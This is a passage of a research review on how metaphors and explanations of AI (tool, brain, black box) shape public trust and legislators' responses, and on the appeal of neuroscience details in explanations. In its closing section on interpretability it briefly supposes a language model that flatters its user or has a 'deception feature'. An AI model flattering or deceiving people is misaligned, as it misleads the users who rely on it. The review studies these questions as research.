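These percentages are relative changes, which are hard to interpret for warmth because even a small rise in a score near zero can be a large percentage increase. For example, a rise from 0.05 to 0.07 is a 40% increase. The direction of the trend is more informative than its size.

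Some of the increase may also come from changes in who took part. Women and people of colour used more human-like metaphors than men and white people did. The share of white participants fell from 74% in May 2023 to 61% in April 2024, and the share of women rose from 49% to 51%, with a peak of 60% in January 2024. These shifts probably cannot account for the whole trend, but the published figures do not separate their effect from the rest of the increase. Cheng and colleagues describe their sample as nationally representative, but they recruited it through Prolific, and in most months fewer than 3% of participants were 65 or older, compared with more than a fifth of American adults.

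The fall in competence matches the later drop Chen and colleagues found in ratings of LLMs' cognitive capacities, although the samples differed in both cases.

### How far metaphors predict trust

After giving their metaphor, participants rated whether AI would be accurate, safe and good for most people, and Cheng and colleagues combined these ratings into a measure of trust. Participants also rated their willingness to adopt AI, for example by relying on its information or sharing personal data with it. The researchers then predicted trust and willingness to adopt in three steps. The table shows the share of the variation between people that each step explains (adjusted r²).

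| Information used | Trust | Willingness to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI tools and date | 12% | 10% |
| The above and which of the 20 metaphors they used | 15% | 13% |
| The above and scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence | 21% | 18% |

The paper's abstract cites the final figures, 0.21 for trust and 0.18 for adoption, as evidence that metaphors "strongly predict" both. Demographics and use of AI account for more than half of each figure. The metaphors and scores together add about 9 percentage points for trust and 8 for adoption.

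Even the full model predicts one person's trust in AI only slightly better than guessing the average for everybody. Its r² is 0.21, which makes the typical error about 11% smaller. This is still a real relationship, and a single sentence would be unlikely to predict much more. Warmth and competence predicted trust about as well as use of AI tools did, while human-likeness mattered less. People who compared AI to a brain or a god trusted it slightly more than others with the same background and scores, by about 0.15 points on a five-point scale. People who compared it to a thief trusted it less.

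### Why the correlation does not show that metaphors cause trust

People may choose a metaphor because of what they already think of AI. For instance, someone who believes AI companies stole artists' work may call AI a thief.

People's trust in science or what they read could also produce both the metaphor and the trust in AI. Brewer, a co-author of the Pandora's box experiment, found in a later national survey that people spontaneously described AI in terms of progress and of Pandora's box. Those who followed technology news were more likely to mention each, and following technology news also predicted changes in their support for AI. Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024), in *Artists or art thieves?*, similarly found that technology news and science fiction predicted support in a survey about AI image generators. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, experience, and innovation*, found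 that trust in science and experience with a chatbot were both related to Americans' concerns about AI. Cheng and colleagues adjusted for which AI tools people had heard of or used, but not for their news habits or trust in science.

The two measurements also overlap. One participant wrote that AI is like a trusted professor "because it always has the right answer". A language model will probably score this as competent, and the same person will probably agree that AI's output is accurate, since both answers express one belief. Question order could strengthen the link further, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who has just called AI a thief might report less trust than if the trust question had come first.

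Two results suggest that the metaphor itself explains little of the difference in trust. Women and non-binary people gave more human-like metaphors than men but trusted AI less, although human-likeness went with slightly more trust in the sample as a whole. In the survey, warm metaphors such as "friend" went with more trust, but Chen and colleagues' companion video led to less trust than their tool video. The video contained much besides the metaphor, and a metaphor people come up with themselves may affect them differently from one they hear from a narrator.

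Cheng and colleagues state that their data cannot establish cause and effect, and they propose following the same people over time. But they also advise developers to be careful with figurative language, and suggest that "tool" may be a more accurate way to think of AI than "genie" or "god". The advice about accuracy is reasonable even without evidence on trust, but it would take an experiment to support the claim that changing the word would change how much people rely on AI.

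### Where the two kinds of survey agree

In both kinds of survey, whether people see AI as good or bad matters more than what they compare it to. Scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence added more to the prediction of trust than the choice among 20 metaphors did, even though the choice of metaphor entered the model first and was therefore credited with any predictive power the two shared. In the experiments, the echo had a clear effect only alongside a claim about power, and pictures of robots or film villains had an effect only alongside a text. Hou and colleagues' human-like verbs, which carried no judgment of AI, had no detectable effect.

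The surveys also all show that people picture AI in different ways. Those who already think of it as a calculator, a genie or a thief may draw different conclusions from the same message. Bingaman and colleagues found some signs of this in exploratory comparisons, where the effect of their messages varied with gender and with how often people attended religious services. All of these samples came from the general public, and legislators, whom other researchers have studied separately, may respond differently.

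About one in ten participants compared AI to a brain without being prompted, as many as called it a tool. Those who made the brain comparison trusted AI slightly more than others did. This may be the most relevant finding for claims to have scanned a model's "brain". No group of answers corresponded to a "black box". Participants explained how they think AI works, not how scientists study it, so their answers cannot show what they would expect a microscope or an MRI scan to find.

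## Evidence from legislators and policy documents

Legislators might be harder to sway than the public because they have staff to brief them and party positions to defend, or easier because many of them must vote on AI bills before they know much about AI. The largest experiment on the question compared stories with facts. Most of the other evidence comes from surveys, hearings and tweets.

### Emails to more than 7,300 legislative offices

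In late 2021, the political scientists Schiff and Schiff ran a preregistered field experiment with an AI think tank, emailing the offices of all US state legislators, more than 7,300 in total (*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, 2023). The emails offered information and invited legislators to a December webinar on AI policy.

Each office received one of six emails at random. The emails either told a story, gave expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each type came in two versions, one about technological competition and the other about ethics. The competition story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

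The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on the story or fact sheet, clicks to register for the webinar, and attendance. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. Legislators of both parties engaged with the ethics emails as much as with the competition emails.

These are relative increases, so their practical size depends on how many control offices engaged. If 10% did, the stories would have raised engagement to 13.4% and the expert information to 12.8%. For control rates between 5% and 20%, the effect of the stories is a d of about 0.07 to 0.16. That is small, but with roughly 2,400 offices per approach, the experiment could reliably detect a d of 0.08.

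Stories worked about as well as facts, but the comparison is imprecise. If the control rate were 10%, the gap of 0.6 percentage points between them would have a margin of error of about 1.9 points, so either could be moderately better. The result is still evidence against the assumption that legislators want only technical information on a technical subject.

Legislative offices were more likely to engage with both stories and expert information if their state had not yet passed laws on AI, or if their legislature had more staff and longer sessions. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma in the second pattern, because the legislatures with the fewest resources probably need the information most.

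### What a click can show

In an article for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff call the stories "persuasive", but their experiment measured attention, not what recipients believed about AI or how they later voted. A click shows only that someone in the office, possibly an aide, opened a link. That person might open a story about China because it alarms them or because they doubt it.

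The control email linked to a website about the think tank, while the others linked to material about AI. Some of the increase may also reflect that offices receiving the AI links had something more relevant to click on.

The experiment also compared whole messages rather than metaphors. The messages covered different subjects (Robert Williams's arrest and the rivalry with China), and the fact sheets contained different information from the stories. The results therefore cannot show whether an office would respond differently to "AI agent" and "AI tool".

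Research on substance use also suggests that stories attract legislators' attention. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials in which researchers sent between 5,946 and 11,212 emails per trial, with or without a personal story. The recipients were federal and state politicians who had already championed the issue, so a story was less necessary to interest them than it would be for most legislators.

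### Framing effects and briefings

There is better evidence that framing can change politicians' decisions, though not about AI. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared their answers with those of other people. The politicians were at least as prone to several common errors of judgment, and framing strongly affected how much risk they would take. But the study tested equivalence framing, which describes the same options in different words, whereas a metaphor for AI usually adds new claims.

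In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) tested whether information changes what legislators do. He spent two years in a state legislature and worked as an intern for its Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs. In the first of three field experiments, he briefed 76 legislators one by one on randomly chosen bills. He told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that the legislature was in the South and that he had prepared briefings on 16 bills.

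Each legislator received briefings on some bills but not others, so Zelizer could compare the same person's behaviour with and without a briefing. He recorded whether legislators cosponsored each bill by publicly adding their name to it. Briefings raised cosponsorship by 60%.

Legislators responded to the content of the briefings as well as to the attention of being briefed. Those who heard a briefing critical of one bill, which contained a drafting error, were less likely to cosponsor it or vote for it.

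In an analysis that added a second year of data, Zelizer found that the briefings also affected legislators who had not heard them but shared an office with someone who had. Their support rose by nearly 80% as much as if he had briefed them directly, though only for bills that reached a vote of the full chamber. A description of AI could therefore influence legislators who never read it, and an experiment that randomises individuals within shared offices would underestimate its effect.

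Briefings most influenced legislators who were already inclined to support a bill, which moved the two sides further apart. Group discussion brought the sides closer together. When a caucus of first-term legislators discussed randomly chosen bills, support rose most among members of the party that had not sponsored the bill. Whether the same information about AI divides legislators or brings them together might therefore depend on whether they receive it separately or discuss it as a group.

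Zelizer chose bills with broad support from both parties, so his effects may not carry over to AI bills that industry lobbyists oppose. He also gave legislators facts they lacked, such as the drafting error in the bill. Merely describing the bills differently would probably have had a smaller effect.

### Whether Congress follows the public

If public discussion shapes how legislators see AI, metaphors could reach them indirectly. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for signs of such influence on Twitter from 2017 to 2019. He collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He then used lists of keywords to identify which tweets and articles concerned innovation, ethics or competition with other countries.

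He then estimated how many more tweets Congress posted about AI in weeks when the public tweeted more about it. The table gives the estimates for a rise of one standard deviation in public tweets.

| Subject | Congress's usual tweets per week | Additional tweets | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22% |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20% |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 (not significant) | 13% |
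| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 (not significant) | 4% |

Congress hardly seemed to influence the public in return, with increases of only 1% to 3%. *New York Times* coverage also predicted tweets from Congress on AI in general (13%) and on innovation (18%).

Schiff concludes that the public has no special influence on how much attention Congress pays to the ethics of AI, although many advocates of public participation expect it to. The data support that conclusion but not the stronger one that Congress follows the public only on economic matters. Based on the published p-values, the estimates for innovation and ethics differ by well under the margin of error. Even the estimate for competition is compatible with an increase of about 20%. Congress posts so few tweets each week that the method could easily miss real influence.

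Schiff warns against interpreting the results as causal, since a news event could prompt both the public and Congress to tweet. People who use the hashtag #AI also differ from the electorate, and a keyword count records which subject a politician raised but not their position on it or the metaphor they used.

Over those three years, the share of Congress's tweets about AI that discussed ethics rose from almost none to about half, while the public's share rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Members of Congress must have taken up the subject largely for other reasons, such as media coverage, advocacy groups or their own staff.

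### Seeing inside the black box in Idaho

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines four AI laws that three states passed between 2019 and 2022. Idaho's 2019 law concerned pretrial risk assessment tools, which help courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. The state's debate included a "seeing inside" metaphor.

The bill originally required proof that these tools were free from bias, and its supporters told a committee that the tools could allow racial bias. Opponents replied that the tools did not consider race or nationality. A lawyer for Idaho's criminal defence attorneys called the bill a solution in search of a problem, because the bail system was already unfair to poor defendants.

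The sponsor, Chaney, a Republican, then changed his emphasis from fairness to transparency. He said that nobody could tell how much weight a tool gave to each factor, and that "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box". The bill narrowly passed the committee. Legislators removed the requirement to show that the tools were free from bias, kept a requirement to open all documents about them to the public, and passed the amended bill unanimously.

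Jacobson and colleagues argue that presenting AI as a new problem, such as a black box, makes bipartisan agreement more likely than linking it to an old dispute such as racial justice. Events in Idaho fit this argument, but the metaphor was introduced alongside several other changes. The amended bill required less, which could explain the wider support by itself. A civil liberties group had also told legislators about a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, which won over some sceptics.

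The bail industry also had a financial interest, because bail companies lose business when courts release defendants without bail, which risk assessment tools encourage. The head of the industry's trade association helped draft and amend the bill, and he too complained to the committee about "black box technology". He may have chosen the phrase to win support for a bill he wanted for other reasons.

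In this debate, "black box" referred mainly to trade secrets. If a company's tool adds up points for things such as previous arrests, publishing the formula lets anyone see how it works, but publishing the numbers in a neural network would not. A legislator who applies the metaphor to both kinds of system may expect a disclosure law to achieve much more than it can.

In the other cases, the effect of wording is hard to isolate because the description of the problem changed along with the legal requirements or the people lobbying. A 2019 Illinois law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews had support from both parties, but some Republicans opposed a 2021 amendment that required certain employers to report applicants' race. In Colorado, a 2021 law on discrimination by AI in insurance passed on a party-line vote, while a 2022 law restricting facial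 recognition won some Republican votes. Ten insurance associations had testified against the first Colorado law or asked for major changes, whereas six academics supported the second.

Jacobson and colleagues also surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022. Of these, 73% considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, and 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait. The parties did not differ significantly on starting now, but 67% of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. On police use of AI, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

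Only about 2% of those invited responded, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. The sample included roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a difference between the parties has a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points. The survey can detect large disagreements, such as the one over policing, but it can't show that the parties agree. It predates ChatGPT, and Jacobson and colleagues report that AI policy has since become more partisan.

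### Cyberspace and other analogies in law

Many legal scholars are confident that metaphors affect regulation. *AI is Like…*, a literature review by Maas for LawAI, a think tank on AI and law, lists 55 analogies for AI, including a tool, a brain, a black box and a companion. Maas argues that such analogies influence which technologies people invent, how academics study them, which problems reach politicians, how politicians understand those problems, and how courts apply the law.

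One of the review's cases is the US military's description of the internet, for over a decade, as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space. According to LawAI, this expanded the military's role in cybersecurity, helped bring about US Cyber Command, and affected how international law applies to cyber operations. The reasoning was presumably that armed forces defend domains, and that cyberspace should have specialised forces because the other domains do. Describing the internet as a public utility might instead have suggested a civilian regulator.

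The evidence that the metaphor caused any of this is much weaker. The military had reason to want a cyber command regardless of the metaphor, because foreign intruders threatened its networks, and it may have adopted "domain" to justify what it already planned. The metaphor also permits other conclusions. LawAI quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who points out that "cyberspace" could mean a separate frontier or one more territory under state control. To show that the metaphor made a difference, historians would need internal papers in which officials changed their plans because of it, or a comparison with countries that faced similar attacks but described the internet differently. LawAI discusses the case in one sentence and provides neither kind of evidence.

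Another case contrasts the tool metaphor with the mind metaphor. In the early 1950s, Soviet propaganda attacked cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as a "bourgeois pseudoscience". Soviet scientists came to see computers as "tools to think with" instead of "thinking machines", and their Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. By then, the United States had begun a $1 billion programme to build machines that think. LawAI suggests that rejecting the comparison between people and machines held Soviet research back. But an official campaign against the field would probably have discouraged research whatever metaphor scientists used.

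LawAI also reports that campaigners who vividly described the injuries weapons cause had some success against blinding lasers and landmines, but less against "killer robots". For experimental evidence that metaphors affect policy, the review cites Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2011 crime study, whose participants were not legislators.

Analogies have a more direct role in court, where judges openly use them to decide which rule applies. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's developer may share some of this protection if a court compares the chatbot to a search engine, but may be liable for the chatbot's answers if the court treats it as their author.

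People can choose an analogy to fit the outcome they prefer. People who sued the makers of AI image generators for copyright infringement called the systems "sophisticated collage tools", which suggests copying. Others have compared the systems to an art inspector who measures every picture, which favors the makers because it suggests study. A judge may also choose an analogy to justify a decision made on other grounds.

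### Too few legislators to test

No published experiment appears to have tested how legislators, their staff or judges respond to different metaphors for AI. The closest recent work is a 2025 conjoint experiment, listed in Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae*, on how members of South Korea's National Assembly want to govern AI. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose features vary at random, which shows how much each feature matters to them. The title suggests that this experiment varies rules for AI rather than descriptions of it.

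Legislators are difficult to study partly because there are so few of them. By Lehr's rule, detecting the average effect that Brugman and colleagues found for metaphors in politics (d = 0.11) would take about 2,600 people in two groups. That is about five times the membership of the US Congress and more than a third of all American state legislators. The 129 who answered the survey by Jacobson and colleagues would be enough to detect only effects of about d = 0.5 or larger.

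An email experiment avoids low response rates, since offices that ignore the message still count as data. Researchers could send every state legislator the same facts about AI under one of two metaphors, with about 3,650 offices in each group, and detect an effect of about d = 0.07, but they would still be measuring clicks. With Zelizer's method, researchers can measure cosponsorship and votes, but they need a legislature that gives them access and enough AI bills to assign at random.

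## Neuroscience details, brain images and the feeling of understanding

Clicks and votes cannot show whether legislators understood what they read about AI or only felt that they did. People often mistake the feeling of understanding for understanding, even with household objects. Psychologists have also found that mentioning the brain can make a poor explanation more satisfying. This matters for interpretability because interpretability researchers also explain behaviour by what happens inside a network, using words such as "neuron" and "circuit".

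### The illusion of explanatory depth

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people how well they understood devices such as zips and can openers, and then made them explain how the devices work. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated their understanding of 48 items. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of how four of the items work. Finally, they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

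People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before. This overconfidence is called the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. If participants had simply become more modest with each rating, the drop should have been similar for all of these. Other researchers have since found the illusion in experts and children.

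One possible reason is that people mistake knowing how to use something for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker, and who wants instructions rather than an explanation of short-range radio waves. As the title indicates, people claim less understanding when the question is clearly about the mechanism. Surveys about AI could easily have this problem, since someone who uses a chatbot every day may say they understand "how it works" and mean that they know what to type.

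The drop may also reflect a more general loss of confidence. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. People may not need to discover a particular gap in their knowledge to realise that they have overrated their understanding.

Newspaper readers rarely have to explain what they have read, so nothing corrects their first impression. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion of understanding could grow when people mistake a source's shallow explanation for a deep one. The neuroscience experiments test a similar idea.

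### Good and bad explanations with irrelevant brain details

Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by a good or bad explanation. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know than when judging what they know themselves, which only restates the finding.

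Each explanation also came in a version with brain details. For the curse of knowledge, the added detail was that brain scans trace the effect to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. All thinking involves the brain, so naming the region does not explain why people make the mistake, even though it sounds informative. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, the added jargon was irrelevant mainly because it translated information already in the description.

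The researchers tested 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. The brain details made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and the students, but not to the experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when the details were added. The student sample was small, but its results suggest that a little training in neuroscience may not protect people from this effect.

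The versions with brain details were longer, and people tend to prefer longer explanations, but later experiments found that length alone did not account for the effect. Technical vocabulary does not seem to be necessary either. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, report that terms such as "fMRI imaging" had no more effect than plain references to "brain scans". (Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, tracks changes in the blood's oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity.)

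### A classroom where the effect did not appear

Since 2008, biology and biochemistry students at the University of Göttingen have rated the curse-of-knowledge explanations as part of a lecture on good scientific practice. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 887 students, who each rated one explanation from −2 to 2.

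| Explanation | Without brain details | With brain details |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad | −0.04 | 0.07 |

The brain details hardly made the bad explanation more appealing to students, who liked the good one better without them, much as the experts had in the original study. Väth and colleagues did not run a statistical test on these data. Results varied so much between years that a clear pattern emerged only after about 400 students, several times the size of any of Weisberg and colleagues' groups.

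Väth and colleagues then ran a preregistered online study with 430 people, from some who had not finished school to neuroscience professors. Each participant rated up to four explanations drawn from all 18 findings in the original study. This time the brain details raised ratings, mostly among people with less expertise. The published estimates imply that the benefit disappears somewhere between a science degree and a doctorate in neuroscience. Unlike Weisberg and colleagues, they found no clear evidence that the details helped bad explanations more than good ones.

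The choice of finding may explain why the classroom result was different. Online participants with roughly the students' level of education also preferred the good explanation of the curse of knowledge when it had no brain details. Average ratings varied about as much across the 18 findings as between good and bad explanations. An experiment that uses a single text about AI could therefore give a misleading result, however many people take part.

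The online participants were also lenient. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated good explanations 0.89 on average and bad ones 0.20, even though the bad ones explained nothing. Some experts rated the bad ones 2 or 3.

### Brain images

McCabe and Castel (2008), in *Seeing is believing*, tested pictures instead of words. In their first experiment, 156 students read three short articles about invented brain research, all with flawed reasoning. One article concluded that watching television improves mathematical ability because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. Each student saw one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with no picture. Students agreed more strongly that the scientific reasoning made sense when the article had a brain image.

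In the second experiment, 128 students gave higher ratings to articles with a brain image than to articles with a similarly colourful map of brain activity that looked less like a brain. In the third, 108 students read a real BBC article about using brain scans to detect lies. Those who saw a brain image with the article agreed more that brain imaging can serve as a lie detector. The reported effect sizes for the three experiments were 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40.

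This evidence was weaker than its later fame suggests. The second experiment's result is significant only with a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. With the usual two-sided test, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. The third experiment had about 54 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only effects above a d of 0.54. In the first experiment, the brain image also gave readers more information than the bar graph. The graph showed only the total activation in the temporal lobe, while the image showed that the two activities involved similar areas within it. The article's argument depended on that similarity, so readers who saw the image had a legitimate reason to find the argument a little more convincing.

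Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, set out to build on the effect but had trouble reproducing it. They therefore repeated the third experiment, which had produced the largest effect, ten times with a total of 1,971 people. Participants included students, members of the public and online workers, and they read the article either on paper or on a screen. Only one of the ten repetitions produced a significant difference.

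Across the new experiments and the original data combined, the brain image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale (95% range 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 points in the original data alone. Answers had a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 points, so the combined estimate is a d of about 0.1, similar to the average effect that Brugman and colleagues found for metaphors in politics. The image may therefore have a tiny effect on readers' judgment, but it does not overwhelm it.

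To check whether readers had become more sceptical of neuroscience in the meantime, Michael and colleagues ran five online experiments on a total of 797 people, using the bad explanations from Weisberg and colleagues. Combined with the original result, these showed that brain details in the text raised satisfaction by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (a d of about 0.4). Over the same few years, the same laboratory found almost no effect of brain images.

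The picture may have had little to add because the article about lie detection already discussed brain scans. An experiment by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015), described in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, supports this. People preferred explanations with irrelevant brain details to those without, but adding a brain image to the details made no further difference. Michael and colleagues also suggest that a brain image means little to readers who do not know what the frontal lobes are. A diagram of a bicycle pump helps people because they can connect it to things they know, but many readers may be unable to do this with a brain scan.

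In the first experiment in Hook and Farah's *Look Again* (2013), 180 people read short research descriptions with brain scans, photographs or bar charts. They rated the scientific reasoning, how interesting, innovative and surprising the research was, and whether it deserved public funding. The type of picture made no significant difference to ratings of the reasoning, but it did affect how interesting and innovative the research seemed, so a picture might make someone want to read an article without making them believe it. On the five ratings combined, people who saw brain scans were the most positive. Across three experiments with 988 people, however, Hook and Farah found little evidence that brain images have a special influence on how people judge research.

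### Sixty experiments combined

Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments from 28 publications, which includes only people without expert knowledge. It reports effect sizes as g, which is almost the same as d but corrects for a slight bias in small samples. The last four rows of the table leave out eight experiments with unusually high or low results.

| Experiments included | Average effect (g) |
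|---|---|
| All 60 | 0.25 |
| All except the eight outliers | 0.20 |
| Each person judged material with and without neuroscience | 0.28 |
| Each person judged only one kind | 0.18 |
| Each person judged only one kind and rated satisfaction, quality or their own understanding | 0.28 |
| Each person judged only one kind and rated how far they agreed or were convinced | 0.09 |

The average effect is small and varies greatly between experiments. With the outliers included, the effect in a new experiment could plausibly be anywhere from −0.22 to 0.72. The true average may also be lower, because small studies with weak results seem to be missing. Only one of the four unpublished studies the researchers found had a significant result.

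The effect is larger when people judge both kinds of material, which suggests that neuroscience looks better when people can compare it with something else. In an experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues (2013), a brain image had an effect of about 0.5 on people who had first seen a version without one, and no effect on people who saw the image first. Newspaper readers normally see only one version of a story, so 0.18 is a better guide to the effect of press coverage than 0.28.

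As in the studies by Michael and colleagues, text had a stronger effect than images. Neuroscience also made people feel more satisfied or better informed but did little to convince them. These two results are hard to separate, because 11 of the 18 experiments on agreement used the same BBC article and the same kind of brain image. The low average of 0.09 may therefore partly reflect the weakness of pictures, although the other seven experiments found equally small effects, between −0.08 and 0.12. The meta-analysts also decided to separate satisfaction from agreement only after looking at the data.

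In an experiment by Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah (2014), neuroscience information greatly increased how well participants said they understood an article (d = 0.94) and slightly raised their ratings of its quality. But it did not make them more convinced or help them spot a flaw in the study that the article described.

Experiments with mock jurors give mixed results, partly because brain evidence can support opposite conclusions. A brain abnormality may make a violent defendant seem less to blame but also more likely to offend again. Some jurors may then favour a shorter sentence and others a longer one, which can leave the average unchanged. The virus metaphor for crime similarly suggested different policies to different readers. In several experiments, neuroscience evidence made mock jurors more likely to choose life imprisonment over the death penalty, which allows for less blame but keeps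 the defendant in prison. Hook and Farah report that mock jurors found neuroscience testimony more convincing than other testimony, but that brain images did not make it any more convincing.

### Why brain details make explanations more satisfying

Researchers have proposed three main explanations. People may be impressed by the prestige of neuroscience, they may like any explanation that refers to more basic processes, or they may think a mental process is more real once someone has located it in the brain.

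Hopkins and colleagues tested the preference for a more basic level by looking beyond neuroscience. They arranged six fields in order, with social science at the top, followed by psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. For findings in each field, they wrote good and bad explanations, with or without irrelevant information from the next level down. One finding was that male anole lizards, which bob their heads to attract females, also do so when they see other males. Some participants read an explanation in terms of behaviour alone, while others read one that also mentioned testosterone, which added nothing to the reason given. (For physics, the extra information was about smaller particles or more fundamental forces.)

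On a scale from −3 to 3, the 259 participants gave explanations with lower-level information an average rating of 1.26, compared with 1.04 for explanations without it. The lower-level information therefore added 0.22 points, while good explanations scored 1.23 points higher than bad ones. It raised average ratings in five of the six fields, so the preference is apparently not limited to information about the brain. However, in separate analyses of each field, the effect was significant only for psychology.

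The participants also rated how rigorous, difficult and prestigious each field is. They rated neuroscience highest, ahead of physics, which fits the prestige explanation and might be why brain details had the clearest effect. But the results for social science fit neither explanation. Psychology is more basic than social science, and participants rated it higher on all three measures, yet adding psychology to social science explanations made them less satisfying. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people dislike explanations in terms of persons and their minds. If so, brain details may appeal to readers partly because they describe an organ instead of a mind.

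The evidence for a general preference has since weakened. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, failed to reproduce it in three preregistered online experiments, some of which used the original materials. They suggest the effect is smaller than previously thought and may be changing over time. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, a replication database entry, lists another failure from a student project. That project is weaker evidence because it also did not clearly find that people prefer good explanations to bad ones.

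Even where the preference exists, it may not be a mistake. Meyer and Keil (2024), in *Circular but Suggestive*, reduced circular explanations to a single sentence each. One said that vocal cords change pitch by making the voice higher or lower, which restates the claim in everyday terms. Another said they do so by altering the frequency of vibrations in the air, which restates it in terms of physics. A real explanation mentioned the throat muscles that stretch or shorten the cords.

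Meyer and Keil asked 260 people to rate on a 100-point scale how much insight such sentences gave them. The circular sentences in lower-level terms scored about 12 points more than those in everyday terms, while the real explanations scored about 19 points more. For the first sentence people saw, before they had anything to compare it with, ratings of the lower-level circular sentences and the real explanations did not differ significantly.

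The researchers argue that the lower-level sentence is informative because it suggests where to look for the mechanism. Someone who thinks of pitch as vibration can ask what in the throat changes the vibrations. In a second study with 89 people, those who found a sentence insightful also tended to say that it narrowed down the possible mechanisms (a correlation of 0.50) and would help them search for more information (0.42). People who said they already knew its content found it just as insightful, although there were few of them and they reported this only after reading the sentence. A lower-level sentence can also be accurate but misleading. Describing a refrigerator as slowing the movement of air particles directs attention away from how the machine works, and participants found the sentences about refrigerators less insightful than the others.

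The idea that the brain makes a mental process seem more real has the least direct support. McCabe and Castel proposed one version, that brain images appeal to readers because they give abstract processes a physical basis. If that were the main reason, images should have had a strong effect, but they did not. Hook and Farah tested a related idea, that brain images fascinate people who think of the mind as separate from the body and are surprised to see thoughts in an organ. In their first experiment, people with this belief responded to the images the same way as people without it. Their questionnaire about this belief may have missed an intuition that nearly everyone shares, even people who reject it when asked. But these experiments measured satisfaction, reasoning and agreement, not whether readers thought the mental process was real, so they cannot show whether the brain makes it seem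 more real.

### Neurons, circuits and features in an artificial network

Of the three explanations, the preference for a more basic level would apply most directly to interpretability, because it does not depend on a brain. Meyer and Keil's experiments used two machines, a refrigerator and a liquid crystal display, and two body parts, and found no consistent difference between the two kinds of system. A report that an AI model's "Texas" features became active before it answered "Austin" also moves to a more basic level, from what the model wrote to what happened inside it.

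Such a report can be a good explanation or a circular one. Suppose researchers find a pattern that is active whenever a model flatters its user, call it the flattery feature, and then say that the model flatters people because this feature is active. This resembles the bad explanations in the experiments, since it restates the behaviour in the vocabulary of the network. Lindsey and colleagues went further by replacing the Texas features and checking that the answer changed too. The neuroscience experiments suggest that untrained readers would notice some of the difference between these two reports but would still give the circular one too much credit. If Wilson and colleagues are right, the extra credit may be very small.

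The prestige of neuroscience would carry over to an artificial network only if readers connect the two. "Neuron" and "brain scan" invite that connection more than "feature" does, and "circuit" could just as easily suggest electronics. The closest evidence comes from Inie and colleagues, who found that words such as "neurons" and "synapses" in product descriptions did not make people trust a product more. But the participants were choosing a product, and the study did not measure how satisfying an explanation feels, which is where neuroscience details have their clearest effect.

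The belief that locating something makes it real would have different consequences for AI than for people. Everybody already accepts that people remember, lie and fall in love, so a brain scan can make them only a little more certain. People disagree about whether a language model can intend to deceive anyone, and a reader might take the discovery of a "deception feature" as proof that it can. Chen and colleagues' machine video hardly changed how much of a mind viewers attributed to LLMs, but it did not test this effect because viewers were not told that such a feature had been found.

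## Experiments on explanations of AI systems

In many experiments on explanations of AI systems, researchers measure only trust and perceived understanding. They can't tell from these ratings whether participants learned from an explanation or just found it satisfying, as people do when an explanation includes irrelevant details about the brain.

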